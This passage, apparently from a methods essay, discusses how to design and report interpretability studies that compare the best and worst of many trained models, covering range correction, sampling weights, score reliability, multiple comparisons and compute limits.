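The original reason for studying only the extremes was the cost of measurement, since breeding another mouse is cheap compared with genotyping it. Automated measures often remove that reason. Trott used a 2022 laptop to examine attention heads at 16 points in the training of every run, a total of 576 saved models. With large language models, the costs are often reversed, and training another model can cost far more than running an automated measure on it.

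A more serious obstacle is that most pools are small. The study of fat mice had 397 animals, while PolyPythias has ten runs at each model size. The likelihood correction uses the spread of scores in the pool, which is hard to estimate from ten scores. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value with ten scores, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 times with 200. *Identity-by-descent genomic selection using selective and sparse genotyping* likewise specifies larger samples when it reports that including ungenotyped siblings can restore accurate estimates of genetic variance.

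### What population a pool of models represents

Researchers in all three sciences correct their estimates to fit a population. Psychologists want the correlation among people in general, and doctors want a test's accuracy among the patients who will take it. Trott asks what the equivalent population would be for language models. He defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and argues that researchers have no clear principles for deciding what counts as a representative sample of these instances. They therefore struggle to say which population a study is about, or why its models were the right ones to examine.

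Some pools of models are random samples from a clearly defined population. If a researcher fixes the design, data and hyperparameters and draws seeds at random, the population is every run that this recipe could produce. Few psychologists have a sample that good. Trott calls different seeds of the same models arguably the simplest possible population. But this population is narrow, so a result for one recipe may not hold for another.

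Once the researcher also varies the hyperparameters, the population depends partly on the researcher's choices, because no natural frequency determines how many of 200 runs should have a high learning rate. The likelihood correction can recover the correlation in those 200 runs from the ten that someone analyzed, but the restored spread is still the one the researcher created. Pools of released models are already selected before a study begins, because developers seldom publish their failed runs.

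In genetics, too, the size of an effect can depend on the group studied. The researchers who studied fat mice bred them from two parental lines, and the share of the variance that a gene explains in that cross may not apply to other mice. Geneticists can accept this limitation because they name the cross and repeat the work in others. Pavlou and colleagues mention a similar view in medicine, that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group and is wrong only when applied to all patients.

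Trott's own results show why it helps to test several populations in turn. The attention heads he studied emerged at about the same point in training at all four model sizes, so that finding extends beyond a single recipe. But the larger models developed this kind of attention somewhat earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. Testing more seeds at one size could not have revealed these differences.

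## How to design and report such a comparison

A lab with 200 trained models and time to analyze only a few has to make several decisions before it looks inside any of them. Most of these decisions become hard to make honestly once the lab has seen the results.

### Before choosing any models

The researcher should first define the pool of models by writing down the training recipe, the number of runs, and the rule for excluding failed runs. That rule should depend only on performance, as Oskin's did, because a researcher who has already seen the models' internals can exclude those that don't fit the pattern.

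Whether to vary the hyperparameters depends on the claim. If the claim is about one training recipe, only the seed should vary, so that no training setting can separate the best runs from the worst. A claim about a network design in general requires varying the settings too. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) argues that changing only the seed yields a small and biased sample of the models a design can produce. To support the broader claim, researchers should draw settings at random and train with at least two seeds at each combination of settings, so that they can compare better and worse models trained in the same way.

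The reliability of the score can be estimated by testing every run on two separate sets of examples of the same size and correlating the results. If it is too low, a larger test may help. Using k times as many examples leaves the real differences alone and divides the variance of the noise by k, so a reliability of R becomes

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

Raising a reliability of 0.50 to 0.80 takes four times as many examples. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.80 takes 76 times as many, or 760,000 images instead of 10,000. It then makes more sense to look for a harder test or a pool whose models really differ.

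Each score needs its own estimate of how much it varies between runs. The three Greek-reasoning runs of Kirouane and Petrocheilos differed by almost 8 points in accuracy, but all three reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length (132 to 152 words).

Finally, the researcher should time the internal measure on two or three models. If it runs automatically in minutes, the best design is to measure all 200 models and analyze the full range, because leaving models out has no benefit.

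### Which models to open

When measuring every model takes too much work, the researcher can examine some of the best and worst models and a random sample from the middle. Preacher and colleagues call this oversampling the extremes and describe it as a milder form of the extreme-groups method. Medical statisticians call a similar design outcome-dependent sampling, and *Applying survey weights to ordinal regression models for improved inference* notes that it can be more efficient than a simple random sample.

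*Standardizing test scores for a target population* describes an example from research on children's language. Researchers screened 6,459 children with a checklist and then drew 636 at random for intensive testing, taking about 40 percent of those at high risk of a language disorder and about 4 percent of the others. The analysis weighted each child by the inverse of their chance of being drawn, so a low-risk child counted roughly nine times as much as a high-risk one. The weighted results therefore described all the children, even though high-risk children were overrepresented among those tested.

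Weighting reduces precision by an amount that depends on how the researcher picks the extremes. Suppose a laboratory can analyze 20 of its 200 models. For four ways of choosing the 20, the table shows how many randomly chosen models would give as much information about the raw slope. It assumes normally distributed scores, a straight-line relation and constant scatter around the line.

| The 20 models opened | Without weights | With weights |
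|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 20 | 20 |
| 10 best and 10 worst | 88 | Impossible |
| 5 best, 5 worst and 10 at random from the other 190 | 63 | 14 |
| 7 at random from the top quarter, 7 from the bottom quarter and 6 from the middle half | 27 | 26 |

In the third design, each middle model has a weight of 19 and each extreme model has a weight of 1. The ten middle models therefore largely determine the estimate, which is less precise than one from 20 models chosen at random. Sampling from the outer quarters avoids this problem because the weights are more nearly equal.

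The third design is better for finding out whether a relation exists, and the fourth design with weights is better for finding out how strong the relation is across the pool. In the third design, the researcher can estimate the slope without weights, because selecting models by score does not bias the slope if the relation is linear. The researcher can use the ten middle models to check that it is.

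Weighting cannot correct for the absence of models that had no chance of selection. *Epigenetic age acceleration enhances prediction of overall survival* describes a lung cancer study that sampled 39 of 369 patients with very short survival and 38 of 551 with very long survival. The researchers weighted both groups but limited their conclusions to patients at these two extremes because they had sampled nobody in between.

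It also helps to record each model's chance of being selected at the time of sampling, instead of estimating it later. In simulations of studies that link gene activity to traits, *Non-random sampling leads to biased estimates of transcriptome association* found an average bias of 73.6 percent without weights, 44.5 percent with estimated weights and 24.4 percent with true weights. A researcher who draws models by a written rule already knows the true weights, although even these left some bias in the simulations.

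### Keeping luck out of the measurement

Researchers should rank the models on one set of test examples and measure their internals on another, because luck on shared examples can create a difference between the best and worst models. Whoever interprets the internals by hand should not know which models scored well.

Researchers should also fix the list of internal measures in advance. Morla and colleagues compared six groups of names with a test that could show that the groups differed, but not which one was extreme. They point out that picking out the lowest group afterwards "carries no error control". The same is true of picking the most striking of 144 attention heads. Psychologists responded to a run of false positives with preregistration, which means publishing the planned analysis before collecting the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this as a precedent for interpretability.

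Researchers can still explore freely in one set of runs if they then test only the leading measure in new ones. They may not have to train the new runs themselves, since some are public. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how attention heads come to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, mainly in two Pythia models. To see whether the findings depended on the seed, the researchers repeated the analysis on nine public seeds of the smaller model, at all 154 checkpoints of each.

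### What to report

A reader can judge a comparison of the best and worst models only with the following information:

- the size and make-up of the pool, including which training settings varied and which runs the researcher excluded
- the distribution of all the scores and their reliability, which reveal failed runs, clusters and noise
- the cut-offs and when the researcher set them, since every new cut-off is another chance of a significant result
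- the number of models opened in each group and how they were picked
- the examples used for the ranking and those used for the internal measure
- a plot of every opened model, with its score and its internal measure
- the raw slope, with an interval computed over models and not over prompts
- any standardized effect, labelled as coming from extreme groups and given alongside its corrected value for the pool
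- the number of internal measures tried, including those that showed nothing
- a plain statement that the shape of the relation in the middle is unknown, if nobody measured it

The raw slope is the most important number to report. *Standardized or simple effect size*, a guide for psychologists, recommends raw effects over standardized ones for most purposes. It also recommends confidence intervals. In its example, a correlation of 0.064 among 31 people has an interval from −0.30 to 0.41, so the near-zero estimate doesn't show that there is no relation. A comparison that finds "no difference" between good and bad models needs an interval for the same reason.

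The guide also includes the range correction, but it describes one term as a ratio of variances when the formula requires a ratio of standard deviations. For a correlation of 0.60 among the five best and five worst of 200 models, using the variance ratio gives an estimated correlation of 0.13 across all 200 instead of 0.30.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, describe a way to calculate a confidence interval that accounts for random variation in both the models and the test examples. They trained the language model BERT from scratch with 25 seeds. Their procedure draws 25 models from these with replacement, resamples the test examples in the same way, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the answer might change with other seeds and other examples. The method works less well with very few models. For a difference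 between two groups of five models, resampling the models gives an interval about a quarter too narrow, so an ordinary t interval is safer.

### One study from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory trains 200 image classifiers that differ only in their random seed. Their test accuracy averages 90.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and the scores have a reliability of 0.80. The researchers examine the five best and the five worst networks and try twelve internal measures on new images. The strongest result comes from a probe that predicts which way an object is facing. The probe's accuracy averages 70.6 percent in the best networks and 66.0 percent in the worst, and it correlates at 0.60 with test accuracy across the ten networks.

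A careless summary might read:

> In a study of 200 networks, sensitivity to orientation strongly determined accuracy (r = 0.60), explaining 36 percent of the differences between networks.

Every number in it is correct, but it would mislead readers in several ways. The researchers examined the internals of ten networks, not 200. The correlation of 0.60 describes those ten, whose scores are far more spread out than those of the pool. Correcting for range reduces the correlation to 0.30 (interval −0.02 to 0.64), which accounts for 9 percent of the variance. The word "determined" implies causation, for which the study has no evidence.

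The raw slope is easier to interpret. The best networks scored about 4.6 points higher on the test than the worst, and their probes were 4.6 points more accurate, so probe accuracy rises by 1.0 point for each point of test accuracy. With ten networks, the 95 percent interval for the slope runs from −0.1 to 2.1.

The summary also leaves out the other eleven measures. A single measure unrelated to test accuracy would show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 7 percent of the time. With twelve such measures, all independent of each other, the chance that at least one does is 56 percent.

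A fair summary is longer:

> From 200 networks that differed only in their seed, we compared the five most accurate with the five least accurate on twelve internal measures. The clearest difference was in the accuracy of an orientation probe, which rose by 1.0 point per point of test accuracy (95 percent interval over networks: −0.1 to 2.1). The correlation was 0.60 in these extreme groups, which corresponds to about 0.30 across all 200 networks if the relation is linear. We did not measure the networks in between. With twelve measures, a result this strong could easily be due to chance.

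The obvious next step is to train 200 new networks and use only this probe. If the correlation in the pool is 0.30, examining the ten best and ten worst networks would give about an 80 percent chance of a significant result. But 0.30 is the largest of twelve estimates, so it is probably too high. If the true correlation is 0.20, the chance falls to about 44 percent. The researchers should therefore examine more networks if they can, including some from the middle of the performance range.

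### What the range correction cannot repair

The corrected value of 0.30 looks like a finished answer, but it allows only for the spread of the scores.

A separate correction for noise in the score divides the correlation by the square root of the score's reliability, which here gives 0.30 / √0.80 = 0.34. Reliability also limits how large the correlation can be. If it were 0.05, no measure with independent errors could have a correlation above √0.05 = 0.22 with the score, except by chance. A corrected value of 0.30 would then suggest chance, or noise that the score and the measure share.

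The range correction also doesn't remove the bias from selecting significant results. With the five best and five worst networks, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant, and the correction reduces this to 0.33. If laboratories publish only significant results, every positive correlation they publish from this design will be at least 0.33 after correction, even if the true value is 0.10.

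The correction also cannot address curvature or confounding. It assumes that the score and the internal measure are linearly related across models whose internals nobody has examined, and it cannot show why the two are related.

### Existing guidance for interpretability and random seeds

Interpretability researchers have begun to write their own standards. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made them impossible to compare. In the paper's example audit, the auditors first define the behavior under study and then fix the checkpoint, seeds, code and test data. To guard against cherry-picking, Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete sets of data and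 reporting the cases that failed.

Barez and colleagues propose judging an interpretability result on five counts: whether it identifies the components that affect the behavior, how much of the behavior it explains, how stable it is, whether the components are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation. Their test of stability includes agreement between seeds, but these are mainly seeds for the interpretability method, such as those used to train a sparse dictionary several times on the same model. Agreement between them shows that the method is consistent, but it doesn't show that another training run of the model would give the same result, so it can't make up for a small sample of models.

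The advice of Méloux and colleagues has the same limit. They recommend repeating a circuit search on resampled inputs and reporting how the result changes with the settings, but the model stays fixed throughout. The settings can matter a lot. In one test on a Llama model, combining scores across inputs in a different way produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was only 0.086, where 1 means identical.

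Reblitz-Richardson recommends first checking that a measure works by testing it on a case with a known answer. In one such check, directions known to carry moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47 on a measure of moral content, while random directions scored as high as 0.557, so a low score at that position in the model was uninformative. Someone who finds no difference between good and bad models should likewise confirm that the measure can detect a difference known to exist. Reblitz-Richardson also advises calculating statistical power before running the experiment.

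Of 85 papers on language processing that mentioned random seeds, 48 used them in ways Bethard considers risky. Half of these relied on a single fixed seed, and the other half compared methods by varying only the seed. Bethard considers it safe to try several seeds and keep the best one. That is reasonable for someone who needs a working model, but a model picked this way should not represent its training recipe in an interpretability study.

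The table compares these recommendations with the list above.

| Requirement | Where existing guidance covers it |
|---|---|
| Variation between inputs | Méloux and colleagues; Sellam and colleagues |
| Intervals over models | Sellam and colleagues |
| Deliberate choice of hyperparameters | Bethard |
| Failed cases and negative results | Lan and colleagues; Barez and colleagues |
| Known-answer checks and power | Reblitz-Richardson |
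| Labelling effects from extreme groups; justifying the omitted middle | Preacher and colleagues, for psychology |
| Correcting for noise in the score | *Standardized or simple effect size*, for psychology |
| Separate examples for ranking and measuring | None of these |

The guidance written for interpretability is strongest on how to analyze a model that has already been chosen. It includes little on how to choose one, and the advice on selecting cases by their scores comes from psychology. Lan and colleagues also warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. A study could satisfy every item above and still have too few models to support a conclusion.

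### When a full pool is unaffordable

The strongest objection to all this is the amount of compute it requires. Each of the 25 BERT runs took about four and a half days on 16 specialized chips, or 1,728 chip-hours, for a total of 43,200. BERT is tiny by current standards, and nobody will train 200 copies of a leading language model to study their attention heads. Even fine-tuning can require many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to confirm their largest effect, of 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Barez and colleagues concede that their protocol may take too many resources for large studies.

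The objection is sound for the largest models but weaker for smaller ones. Sellam and colleagues released their 25 models so that others would not have to train them, and the PolyPythias runs are also public. Researchers can look for a relation across these models, then check whether a large model fits it. They can also fine-tune one large model many times, which is far cheaper than retraining it, as long as they claim to explain only differences that arise in fine-tuning.

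Sometimes there are only two models, one good and one bad. Trott distinguishes describing an individual case from looking for general laws, and a comparison of two models can be good research of the first kind. It can establish that these two networks solve a task differently. It can also refute a universal claim, because one strong model without a certain circuit shows that not all strong models need it.

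Experiments on the two models can provide causal evidence. If transplanting a representation from the good model improves the bad one, that representation made a difference in the bad model. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, warns that when an experiment copies activations, the effect may travel through parallel or normally dormant pathways, so a measurable effect does not prove that the researcher has found the route the model ordinarily uses. The paper asks researchers to state such assumptions whenever they use causal language, or to avoid that language.

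Comparing two models cannot show that a property correlates with quality. Even if a measure is unrelated to quality, the better model will have the higher value half the time, however many prompts the researcher uses.

Adding a few pairs of models would help more than adding a few thousand prompts. Suppose a researcher finds six pairs from six independent sources, where the two models in each pair were trained in the same way but perform differently, and chooses one internal measure in advance. If the measure is unrelated to quality, the chance that all six differences have the same sign is 2 in 64, or about 3 percent. Such a result could support a claim about the direction of the difference across several training recipes, but not about its size or the shape of the relation between the measure and performance.
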